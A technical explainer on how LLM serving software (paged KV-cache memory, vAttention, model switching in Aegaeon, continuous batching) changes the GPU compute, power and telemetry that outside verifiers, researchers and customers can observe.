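# How the software that serves language models changes the compute use an outsider can observe

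## How a language model is served, and what an outsider can measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company that offers one to the public runs it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, accepts requests from many users at once, selects which requests the GPUs process at each moment, and manages the memory each one needs. Engineers call running the model inference, to distinguish it from training, which produces the model.

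People outside the company have several reasons to want to know how much computation such a service uses. A United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so a verifier would have to determine which of the two an operator's GPUs are doing. Researchers want to estimate how much electricity AI consumes, and customers want to know what they are paying for. They all have to infer the computation from indirect evidence such as power use, network traffic, token counts, prices and delays. The serving engine affects how this evidence relates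 to the computation, because its settings change how much chip time, energy and arithmetic go into each piece of text.

### From prompt to last token

A serving engine works on tokens, which are common fragments of text, each with its own number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token in Meta's Llama 3 models covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English. The model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and unchanged during inference. The engine loads the weights into GPU memory when it starts. The weights are arranged in layers, and the computation for every token passes through each layer in order.

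Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about 4,000 characters, and the model's answer is 200 tokens long. All the prompt tokens are available at the start, so the engine can process them in parallel. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the answer. The engine generates the remaining 199 tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. At each step, it appends the newest token to the text and runs only that token through all the layers to get the next one. This phase, called decode, ends when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

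Tokens influence one another through an operation called attention. In every layer the model computes a key and a value for each token, two short lists of numbers. To process a new token, it computes a query, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and blends their values according to how well the keys match. Keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the engine stores them in GPU memory. That store is the KV cache. Without it, each decode step would have to process the whole text again. Its size follows from the model's design:

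KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the lists it uses. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 80 layers, 64 attention heads and 8 KV heads, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. In this model, each group of eight attention heads shares one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large.

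By the end of the answer, the example request occupies about 0.39 GB of memory. Engines usually allocate this memory in small blocks as a request grows, a method called paged memory. When the request finishes, the engine can free the blocks or keep them in case another request begins with the same text.

### The arithmetic limit and the memory limit

Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Training takes about 6, because it also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 blocks of weights called experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token.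 Dense models such as Llama-3.1-70B use all their weights for every token.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives this term as 12 × layers × hidden size × text length for training, and inference needs a third of that. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token between layers) of 8,192, so each token already in the text adds about 2.6 million FLOP to the computation for the next one. After 1,000 tokens, attention accounts for about 2% of the total. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar share for the pretraining of a different model. After about 54,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights do, and Llama 3.1 accepts texts of 128,000 tokens. An estimate from parameter counts alone is therefore far too low for very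 long documents, though it is good for ordinary chat.

The running example from here on is Llama-3.1-70B in 16-bit precision on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The model has about 70.6 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 141 GB, and at two operations per parameter, each token requires 141 billion FLOP. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s and a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic (a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP). The weights would fill one H200 and leave no room for the KV cache, so the example needs two. Each GPU holds half of every weight matrix, and the two exchange partial results within each layer. Together they have 282 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a peak of 1,978 teraFLOP/s.

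A GPU has to fetch weights and KV cache from its memory before it can calculate with them, and it can fetch the next batch of numbers while it works on the last. The slower of the two activities therefore sets the pace. *EfficientRollout* (2026) writes the rule, known as the roofline model, in this form:

step time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ arithmetic rate)

Prefill of the 1,000-token prompt takes 141 teraFLOP, which needs at least 71 milliseconds on the two GPUs. Reading the 141 GB of weights once takes only 14.7 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. With a single request in flight, a decode step needs 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic to produce one token, but the GPUs must still read all the weights. That read takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. Prefill accounts for five sixths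 of the whole request's arithmetic but only 2% of its time.

The crossover is where the two times are equal. An H200 can do 989 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 206 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for one request at roughly one to two FLOP per byte. Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 200 tokens in the same step. A prompt easily supplies that many. Decode can approach that number only if the engine works on many requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

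These times are lower bounds, and real systems exceed them by varying amounts. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed decode for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one request at a time. Qwen-2.5-7B ran at about 81% of the bandwidth limit on an L4, a slow GPU, but at only 27% on an H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth. Chen attributes the gap to the delay each time the host processor launches one of the many small programs that make up a step. Recording the sequence of programs once and replaying it sped up decode by a factor of 1.26 on the H100 and 1.03 on the L4. The H100 still reached only about a third of its limit, so launch delays seem to explain only part of the gap.

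Splitting a model across GPUs adds another loss. Han and Qu (2026) spread an 8-billion-parameter model over four RTX A5000 cards and traced about 80% of the shortfall per token to coordination between the cards (*Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*). Fixed delays should take up a smaller share of each step in the running example, where each GPU reads more than 70 GB per step, but 14.7 milliseconds is still the best case.

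### Four things called compute usage

In reports on AI, "compute usage" can mean at least four quantities. Chip-hours measure how long an operator has GPUs assigned to a job, even if they sit idle. Operations performed are counted in FLOP. Energy is the electricity used, as metered. Useful output is what someone wanted from the machine, usually tokens. The table gives all four for an hour on the two H200s at the ideal limits, spent either decoding one request at a time or prefilling long prompts back to back.

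| Quantity | One request in decode | Continuous prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2 | 2 |
| Operations | 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP | 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Energy, GPUs only | at most 1.4 kWh | at most 1.4 kWh |
| Useful output | 245,000 tokens written | 50 million tokens processed |

Chip-hours are identical while operations differ by a factor of 200. Each GPU's 700-watt power limit sets the ceiling on energy use, but actual use is lower and does not closely follow the number of operations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports training jobs on six GPU models. At the smallest batch size, the GPUs did about 1% of the arithmetic they were capable of, compared with 28 to 44% at the largest, yet they drew around 60% as much power as at the largest. Useful output is the hardest of the four to quantify, because processing an input token and generating an output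 token take different amounts of time for the same arithmetic.

Even "operations performed" can mean two things. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, like most accounts of training, counts the operations the model requires and excludes any that the software repeats to save memory. A chip's counters record every operation the chip executes, including repeated operations and padding.

### What "utilisation" measures

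Operators most readily quote the GPU-utilisation counter, which the driver of every NVIDIA data-centre GPU reports. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) were executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The counter does not measure how much of the chip a kernel occupies or how fast it works.

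Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares the arithmetic a model needs with what the hardware could do:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second

In the running example with one request in decode, the GPUs produce at most 68 tokens per second. Each token takes 141 billion FLOP and the GPUs' peak is 1,978 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU is at most 0.5%. The utilisation counter can still read 100%, because it counts all the time a kernel is executing, including time spent waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Here, that wait takes up nearly all of the kernel's execution time.

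Measurements show that a GPU can report high utilisation while doing little computation. In Enskat and Wiesner's runs, an AMD MI210 reported 100% utilisation at every batch size, even at batch size 1, where its MFU was about 1%. The NVIDIA cards reported only 40 to 55% at batch size 1 and levelled off near 90%, so equal readings from two vendors can correspond to very different amounts of work. In inference, too, the same chip time can yield very different amounts of computation. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports an MFU of 0.096% for an audio-language model that handled requests one after another on a single H100, and 9.95% for the same model under vLLM, with the same chip-hours per hour in both cases.

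NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a monitoring program for server GPUs, offers finer counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documents the main ones:

- SM activity is the share of time in which a streaming multiprocessor, one of the hundred or more processing blocks on the chip, had at least one group of threads assigned to it. Threads that are waiting for memory still count as active.
- SM occupancy is the number of thread groups present, relative to the most the multiprocessor can hold.
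- Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were working.
- Memory bandwidth utilisation is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from GPU memory. About 80% is the practical maximum.
- NVLink and PCIe counters give bytes per second over the links to other GPUs and to the host computer.

When the server decodes a single request, memory activity should be high and tensor activity low, so this set of counters distinguishes cases that look the same on the basic counter. Reading these counters requires administrator rights on the machine.

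Even finer counters don't measure useful arithmetic. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, profiled vLLM on an H100 with a developer tool that measures how hard the multiprocessors work. In the dense layers, it showed utilization of 73 to 97% during prefill and 6.5 to 12.7% during decode with one to eight requests in flight. The decode readings overstated useful matrix arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64, because the H100's matrix units work on blocks of 64 rows and each request fills only one row in decode. With a single request, the other 63 rows are padding. At 32 requests in flight, the tool showed about 72% for one model, although half of each block was still empty.

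MFU avoids that problem because it is calculated rather than read directly. The calculation requires the model's active parameter count, the numerical precision and the number of tokens processed, which an outsider often has to get from the operator. Using the wrong peak rate as the denominator can also distort the result. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H200 at 16 bits, but that rate applies only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, so dividing by it halves the MFU of an ordinary model. A low MFU does not prove that hardware is idle or that somebody is hiding work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for its own pretraining, about half the 40% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends as a target.

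### Channels open to an outsider

An outsider can draw on six kinds of observation, which differ in who has access and in how far the operator could distort them.

| Channel | What it gives | Who can obtain it | What the operator could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, clock speeds, bus traffic | The operator; a cloud provider, for its tenants; a verifier only through the operator's software | Every value, unless the hardware protects the readings |
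| Current probe | Rapid changes in the current one GPU draws | A verifier with physical access | The workload, but not the reading of a guarded probe |
| Facility meter | Total power of a site | The utility, the site's owner, a regulator with legal powers | The mix of loads behind the meter; supply that bypasses it |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing of data between machines; content, if unencrypted | A verifier with taps on the cables | Dummy traffic; links without a tap |
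| Token counts and prices | Billed input and output | Customers; prices are often public | Both, since the operator sets them |
| Response times | Delay before the first token and between later ones | Any customer | Added delay; a smaller model in place of the declared one |

Telemetry means the readings that a chip or its driver reports about itself. It is detailed, and collecting it adds little overhead. Rahman and Tajdari collect nine signals once a second with no measurable slowdown of the work, and none of the nine exposes weights, prompts or training data. Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who controls the machine. A cloud tenant controls the programs that run on the rented GPUs but not the host operating system or the hardware, so the cloud provider can trust what it reads. A company that owns its GPUs controls the entire software stack. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari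 assume that the hardware prevents the owner from switching off or altering the counters and from feeding invented values into the verifier's channel. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that without these protections, an operator could replay a recording from permitted work while the GPU does something else.

Remote collection does not remove the difficulty. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent for the company's Fleet Intelligence service that gathers clock speeds, memory use and much else, but the agent runs on the enrolled machine itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead explores tests of timing and memory behaviour meant to work when neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy. These tests give statistical signs that a GPU is busy, but they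 do not count its operations.

Telemetry can be inaccurate even when no one has falsified it. Wang and colleagues note that the power sensors on A100 and H100 GPUs sample only part of the running time and may average over a window, so the readings can understate short spikes or miss them.

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. An operator who wants to disguise a workload from such a probe has to change the work itself, and the four disguises they tried for training cut training speed by 28 to 69%. This method requires access to each monitored machine, and probably a continuing presence on site. Their sensor also responds only to changes in current faster than 34 cycles a second, so it shows the timing of the work but cannot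 replace an energy meter, because it does not measure average power.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes power accounting at the scale of a building, in which a verifier calculates the expected power consumption from the number and type of declared chips and compares it with the actual draw. This is meant to detect undeclared chips, a less ambitious task than measuring what the declared ones compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that record a random sample of the traffic between machines. It also warns that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, which gives operators a legitimate reason to restrict what such a device may transmit.

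Customers cannot access this equipment, but they can count tokens and time the answers. The operator reports the token count on the bill. A customer who has the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can check the count for visible text, but not for intermediate reasoning that the service bills and does not show. The two standard timing measures, both used in *Requests of a FEATHER Must Flock Together* (Rathi, Preeti and Vutukuru, 2026), are time to first token, which reflects prefill, and time between tokens, which reflects decode. Queueing and network delays add to the time to first token. An operator can deliberately slow an answer but cannot deliver it faster than the hardware allows for the model in use, so a fast answer is stronger evidence than a slow one. Timing also remains useful at loads where power readings stop being informative. Wang and colleagues found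 that more requests, longer prompts or larger models raise a GPU's power draw only until it reaches its limit, after which further load lengthens response times.

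## Memory management: fitting more requests on a GPU

Each request being processed needs GPU memory for its KV cache, so the amount of memory limits how many requests can share a decode step. This in turn limits how much computation the GPU does in an hour.

Suppose the engine in the running example can use 90% of the two H200s' memory, or 254 of 282 GB. The weights take up 141 GB, which leaves about 113 GB for the KV cache, ignoring the few gigabytes a real engine needs for intermediate results. At 0.33 MB per token, that is enough for about 340,000 tokens. How many requests fit depends on how the engine divides the space.

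### Reserving space for the longest possible answer

Early serving systems stored each request's KV cache in one contiguous block of memory, because most deep learning software is built for data stored that way. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so these systems reserved enough space for the longest request they allowed. If the limit is 8,192 tokens, each request reserves 2.7 GB, and 41 requests fit in the 113 GB. If the requests average 2,000 tokens, three quarters of the reserved space is empty. If the limit were the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts, only two requests would fit.

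Some of the empty space will hold tokens that the request generates later, but the rest is never used because the answer ends before the limit. Gaps between the reserved stretches are also wasted when they are too small for a new request. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, profiled systems of this kind and found that only 20.4 to 38.2% of the memory for the KV cache held actual tokens.

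### Paged memory

Kwon and colleagues' remedy, PagedAttention, applies a standard operating-system technique to the KV cache. An operating system divides memory into small pages of equal size and gives a program whichever pages are free. A table records where each page is, so the program can treat its pages as one continuous stretch. Kwon and colleagues built the vLLM engine around PagedAttention.

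At start-up, the engine divides the cache space into blocks. With 16 tokens per block, vLLM's default in 2023, a block in the running example takes 5.2 MB, so the 113 GB of cache space holds about 21,500 blocks. When a 1,000-token prompt arrives, the engine assigns it 63 free blocks, which can be anywhere in the cache. It lists them in order in the request's block table and records how many slots in each are full. The first eight tokens of the answer fill the last block's remaining slots. The engine then adds a 64th block, and by the end of a 200-token answer the request holds 75. At every decode step, the attention program uses the table to find the request's blocks and reads the keys and values from them. When the request finishes, other requests can use its blocks.

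A request now wastes at most part of its last block, and blocks of equal size leave no unusable gaps. *vLLM*, the post by Kwon, Li and colleagues that announced the engine, reports waste of under 4%, down from 60 to 80% in earlier systems. In the running example, about 170 requests averaging 2,000 tokens fit where 41 did before.

Block tables also let the engine store shared text once. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, each answer's table points to the same prompt blocks. The engine counts how many answers use each block and copies a shared block only when it has to write new text into it for one of them. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, this saved 6 to 10% of the blocks with short instructions and 16 to 31% with longer conversations. Sharing saved 38 to 66% with beam search, which develops several candidate answers and repeatedly drops the weakest, because the candidates have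 much of their text in common. Separate requests that begin with the same text can share blocks too, which is the basis of prefix caching.

Because the engine admits requests without reserving room for their whole answers, it can run out of blocks before the answers are finished. In Kwon and colleagues' design, vLLM then pauses the requests that arrived last. It evicts all of a request's blocks or none, since every step uses all of them. To resume a request, the engine either copies its blocks back from the host computer's memory or computes them again. Recomputation treats the prompt and the unfinished answer as one new prompt, so it takes only one prefill. With blocks of 16 to 64 tokens, the two methods performed about equally well.

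An outsider's readings would depend on whether the software recomputes a request's cache or copies it. Recomputing the cache of a 2,000-token request takes 282 teraFLOP and produces no new text, so an estimate based on billed tokens misses that work. Copying the cache takes almost no arithmetic but moves 0.66 GB between GPU and host in each direction.

### How much paging gained

Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on A100 GPUs with Meta's OPT models of 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters and with LLaMA-13B. They took the lengths of prompts and answers from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Alpaca, a set of much shorter instructions. Requests arrived at random times, and they raised the request rate until delays grew sharply. They report that vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same delay.

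vLLM's gain depends heavily on the system it is compared with. Orca, the strongest rival, was not publicly available, so Kwon and colleagues wrote their own versions of it. On the ShareGPT conversations, vLLM sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of a version that always reserved the maximum length, and 1.7 to 2.7 times that of an idealised version that received the true answer lengths in advance. The largest gain, up to 22 times the request rate of NVIDIA's FasterTransformer, came from better scheduling as well as better memory use.

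The extra throughput came from processing more requests at once. With OPT-13B, vLLM handled 4.3 times as many at a time as the version of Orca that reserves the maximum memory for each request. The advantage shrank in a test where memory was plentiful, with the 175-billion-parameter model on eight 80 GB GPUs and short Alpaca requests, because arithmetic limited most of the systems there. Paging therefore raises the computation per chip-hour where memory limited it, and has little effect elsewhere.

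### vAttention's objection

Paging also slows down attention, because the attention program has to look up every block. Kwon and colleagues measured theirs as 20 to 26% slower than FasterTransformer's, but considered the loss small because it affects only attention. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *vAttention*, consider it a reason to do without the method. Developers also have to rewrite each new attention program to work with scattered blocks, and the engine duplicates the address translation that the operating system and GPU driver already do. For long prompts, Prabhu and colleagues measured paged prefill programs up to 37% slower than ordinary ones in FlashAttention-2, a widely used library, and up to 42% slower in FlashInfer, another library. The paged programs executed 7 to 13% more instructions for the same result, and a chip's counters would include these extra instructions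 in their totals.

vAttention instead reserves a contiguous range of virtual addresses for each request, large enough for its maximum length. This is practical because a process has 128 TB of virtual addresses available. vAttention attaches physical memory only as the request grows. The cache's virtual addresses stay contiguous, so existing attention programs work unchanged.

vAttention had to work around two limits of NVIDIA's software. First, attaching memory is slow. Extending one request in a 60-layer model takes 120 rounds of calls and about 5 milliseconds. Since each request grows by one token per decode step, vAttention can attach the memory for the next step while the current one is running. Second, NVIDIA's interface allocates memory in pieces of at least 2 MB, which brings back some of the earlier memory waste. vAttention uses a modified driver that allows 64 KB pieces, which raised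 the maximum number of requests in flight from 187 to 240 for a 6-billion-parameter model.

On documents of 64,000 to 192,000 tokens, vAttention completed 1.13 to 1.23 times as many requests per minute as the paged versions of the same two libraries. Nearly all of that gain came from prefill. In decode, vAttention only matched the best paged program, probably because the GPU can do the extra lookups while it waits for memory. With short prompts, attention is a small part of the work, and prefill speed hardly changed in FlashAttention-2. The objection therefore matters most for services that read long documents and write short answers.

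Current practice combines the two ideas. According to vLLM's November 2026 documentation, the engine still divides the cache into blocks, now of 64 tokens by default. On NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, it also reserves a range of virtual addresses at start-up and attaches physical memory after a warm-up run, when it can measure how much is free. It does this to set the size of the whole cache, whereas vAttention attaches memory request by request. The larger blocks waste little memory. If 170 requests each leave half a block empty, they waste 1.6% of the cache.

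### Moving the cache elsewhere, or shrinking it

An engine can also keep KV cache outside the GPU. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves evicted blocks in the host computer's memory, in storage or on other machines, and loads them back when a request needs them. Loading is usually much faster than recomputing. In the running example, the cache of a 2,000-token text is 0.66 GB. Loading it over a 32 GB/s PCIe link takes about 20 milliseconds, while recomputing it takes both GPUs at least 143 milliseconds at full arithmetic capacity.

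vLLM's developers measured the effect for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, with 10,000 prompts of 512 tokens. Throughput rose by a factor of up to nine as more of the prompts already had their KV cache in the host's memory. The delay before the first token only halved. The same GPU thus accepted up to nine times as many input tokens per second, but it loaded the results for many of them instead of computing them. An estimate that multiplies input tokens by FLOP per token would be far too high. PCIe counters would register the transfers, and when the cache comes from other machines, network traffic rises as well. Offloading to host memory is off by default in vLLM, so an outsider cannot assume either case.

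Storing each number in the cache with fewer bits has a similar effect on capacity. vLLM supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats. With 8 bits, the running example's cache holds about 690,000 tokens, or 340 requests of 2,000 tokens. With 4 bits, it holds somewhat less than twice as many tokens as with 8, because it also stores a scaling factor for every 16 values. Rounding can make the model less accurate, and vLLM logs a warning about this when an operator selects one of these formats. The default is usually the model's own precision, but for some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, it is 8 bits.

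### Why "memory used" stays flat

The amount of GPU memory in use is close to useless as a measure of how busy a serving engine is. In the online discussion *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a vLLM user asks why the engine takes up almost twice as much memory as expected. This happens because vLLM reserves as much memory as it can for KV-cache blocks in advance and writes into them later. The driver counts a reserved block as used whether or not it holds any tokens.

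The table shows the result for the running example, assuming that the engine takes its full share of memory at start-up.

| Share of GPU memory and storage method | Space for KV cache | Requests of 2,000 tokens that fit | "Memory used", idle or full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8,192 tokens reserved per request | 113 GB | 41 | 254 GB |
| 90%, paged | 113 GB | about 170 | 254 GB |
| 90%, paged, 8-bit cache | 113 GB | about 340 | 254 GB |
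| 92%, paged | 118 GB | about 180 | 259 GB |
| 100%, paged | at most 141 GB | at most 210 | nearly 282 GB |

An outsider also can't infer the model's size from the reading. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits, but the engine would fill the rest of its share with a larger cache, so the driver would still report 254 GB. The reading would probably be no more informative with vAttention, which also obtains physical memory at start-up and attaches it to requests later.

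The memory reading reflects a setting, the share of GPU memory the engine may use, which varies between deployments. vLLM's default was 90% in an earlier version and 92% by mid-2026. It is now 100% where the engine sizes the cache from measured memory and 92% elsewhere. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* still gives 90% for the company's packaged version. On Amazon's Trainium chips, the default in AWS's *determine_available_memory design* limits the KV cache to 30% of the memory the engine may use. An operator can choose any other value, such as 50% for each of two engines sharing a GPU. Anything else that needs GPU memory, including any space set aside for a verifier, leaves less for the KV cache, so fewer requests fit.

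vLLM itself reports a more informative figure, the percentage of the reserved cache that active requests occupy, as the forum thread *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint* explains. This percentage follows the load, but it comes from the operator's software and measures stored tokens rather than requests or computation. A log in another thread, *V1 GPU not free gpu memory*, shows 99.3% of the cache in use with a single request running. In the running example, either one request of 128,000 tokens or 64 requests of 2,000 tokens would occupy 37% of the cache, but the 64 requests would produce 64 tokens per decode step instead of one.

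### Many models on shared GPUs

The GPUs discussed so far serve one model, but a cloud company may offer hundreds. Customers seldom use most of them, yet each model's weights must be in GPU memory before it can answer. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for selling access to models. Of 779 models, the least popular 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests and occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. On average, a GPU assigned to one of the popular models therefore handled about 16 times as many requests as a GPU assigned to one of the unpopular models.

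Placing several models in one GPU's memory helps only a little, because two or three fill it. Another approach is to load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the request is finished. Xiang and colleagues show why this also falls short. If each of M models receives λ requests per second and a request takes T seconds, then

expected number of active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If each model receives 0.037 requests per second and each request takes about 17 seconds, nearly half of the models are active at any moment. A GPU that must finish each request before switching models can then serve only about two models without making customers wait.

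Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer. This works because a GPU can generate text faster than the service has promised to deliver it. In one of the paper's examples, three models share a GPU, each decode step takes 25 milliseconds, and customers expect a token every 100 milliseconds. The GPU runs each model for 3 seconds, generating 120 tokens per request, and spends another 3 seconds in total on switching. A round therefore takes 12 seconds, and 120 tokens last 12 seconds at the promised pace, so customers receive a steady stream even though their model is off the GPU most of the time.

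The scheme depends on switching models quickly. Starting an engine for a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 26.9 seconds, so Aegaeon keeps the engine running and replaces only the weights and the KV cache. It stores weights in the host's memory and often loads the next model while the current one is still working. Switches took less than a second. Aegaeon reserves about 90% of GPU memory in a single piece at start-up, so "memory used" should stay flat when one model replaces another. Traffic over the PCIe link would be a better sign of a switch, because each switch to a 13-billion-parameter model moves 26 GB of weights.

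On a test system with 16 H800 GPUs, Aegaeon served up to seven models per decode GPU and sustained 2 to 2.5 times the request rate of ServerlessLLM, which switches models only between requests. This advantage depends on slack in the deadlines for delivering tokens. When the first token was due within 2 seconds and later ones every 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that kept two models in memory.

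Alibaba Cloud has deployed Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio. Xiang and colleagues describe a deployment in which Aegaeon cut the number of H20 GPUs needed to serve 47 models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%, and they observed no missed delivery targets over 70 hours. Twenty-eight of the models run on one GPU each and 19 on four, so a single copy of every model needs 104 GPUs. On average, the fleet had room for more than eleven copies of each model before the change and two after it. Most of the saving seems to come from keeping fewer spare copies for busy moments, which fast switching makes possible.

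Before the change, average GPU utilisation ranged from 13.3% on the least heavily loaded instance to 33.9% on the most heavily loaded. Afterwards it was 48.1%. Multiplied by the number of GPUs, these percentages are equivalent to 159 to 404 fully busy GPUs before the change and 102 after it. The paper does not show that traffic was similar in both periods, but if it was, total busy time also fell while customers received the same service.

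A chip count therefore sets an upper limit on an operator's workload but no useful lower limit. The same models needed 5.6 times as many GPUs under one serving system as under another. On a smaller scale, Kwon and colleagues report that the research group LMSYS halved the number of GPUs behind its public chatbots in 2023 by adopting vLLM. The uncertainty is greatest for rarely used models, because their GPUs have the most idle time that better software could use. This matters to a verifier who accepts an operator's declaration of how many chips it needs for inference. An operator that declared 1,192 GPUs for these 47 models and then installed a system like Aegaeon could use 979 of them for other work without its customers noticing a difference.

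## Batching: more tokens from the same hardware

With paged memory, the two H200s can hold about 170 requests of 2,000 tokens each, and each read of the weights during decode can serve all of them. An engine benefits from this capacity only if it keeps the batch full, which depends on when requests can join and leave.

### Static and continuous batching

Early engines such as NVIDIA's FasterTransformer used static batching, which meant they took a group of requests, ran prefill for all of them, and decoded until the longest answer was finished. New requests had to wait until then. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of waste in this method. As short answers finish, the batch shrinks, but every step still reads all the model's weights. Static systems also pad short requests with zeros to the length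 of the longest one, and the GPU does arithmetic on the padding.

Orca, a research system from 2022, lets requests join or leave after every step. This is continuous batching, which NVIDIA calls in-flight batching, and vLLM and most other current engines use it. Suppose an engine has room for two requests and four are waiting. Request A needs eight decode steps, B needs two, and C and D need three each. Leaving out prefill, the two methods fill the steps like this:

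| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, place 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | C | C | C |
| Static, place 2 | B | B | – | – | – | – | – | – | D | D | D |
| Continuous, place 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | | | |
| Continuous, place 2 | B | B | C | C | C | D | D | D | | | |

Both methods produce 16 tokens, but static batching reads the weights 11 times and continuous batching 8 times. Continuous batching also completes C's answer after step 5 instead of step 11. The difference grows with batch size, because one long answer in a static batch of 41 can leave 40 places empty.

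### Ideal decode limits for the running example

A decode step has to read the weights once and the KV cache of every request in flight. As long as memory sets the pace,

step time = (weights + requests × KV cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

A 2,000-token request takes up 0.66 GB of cache. With 171 requests in flight, the two H200s read 141 GB of weights and 112 GB of cache per step, which takes 26.4 milliseconds at 9.6 TB/s. The arithmetic takes only 12.2 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth is still the limit. Each step yields 171 tokens, or about 6,500 per second. At 141 billion FLOP per token, that is 915 teraFLOP/s, 46% of the peak of 1,978. The table gives the same calculation for three batch sizes. The middle row uses the number of requests that fit when the engine reserves 8,192 tokens for each.

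| Requests in flight | Read per step | Step time | Tokens/s, all users | Tokens/s per user | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 GB | 14.8 ms | 68 | 68 | 0.5% |
| 41 | 168 GB | 17.5 ms | about 2,300 | 57 | 17% |
| 171 | 253 GB | 26.4 ms | about 6,500 | 38 | 46% |

The GPU-utilisation counter can read close to 100% in all three rows, although the two GPUs do 96 times as much useful arithmetic per hour in the last row as in the first. Power draw rises with batch size, but by much less than throughput. Batch size can also change the rounding in the model's calculations, so a repeated request may give slightly different numbers.

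Batching spreads the time spent reading the weights over many requests, but each request has its own KV cache to read. In the running example, each additional request adds 0.068 milliseconds of reading and 0.071 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic would take longer than reading only at several thousand requests, far more than fit in memory. The earlier figure of about 200 tokens per step to keep the arithmetic units busy holds only when the cache is small compared with the weights.

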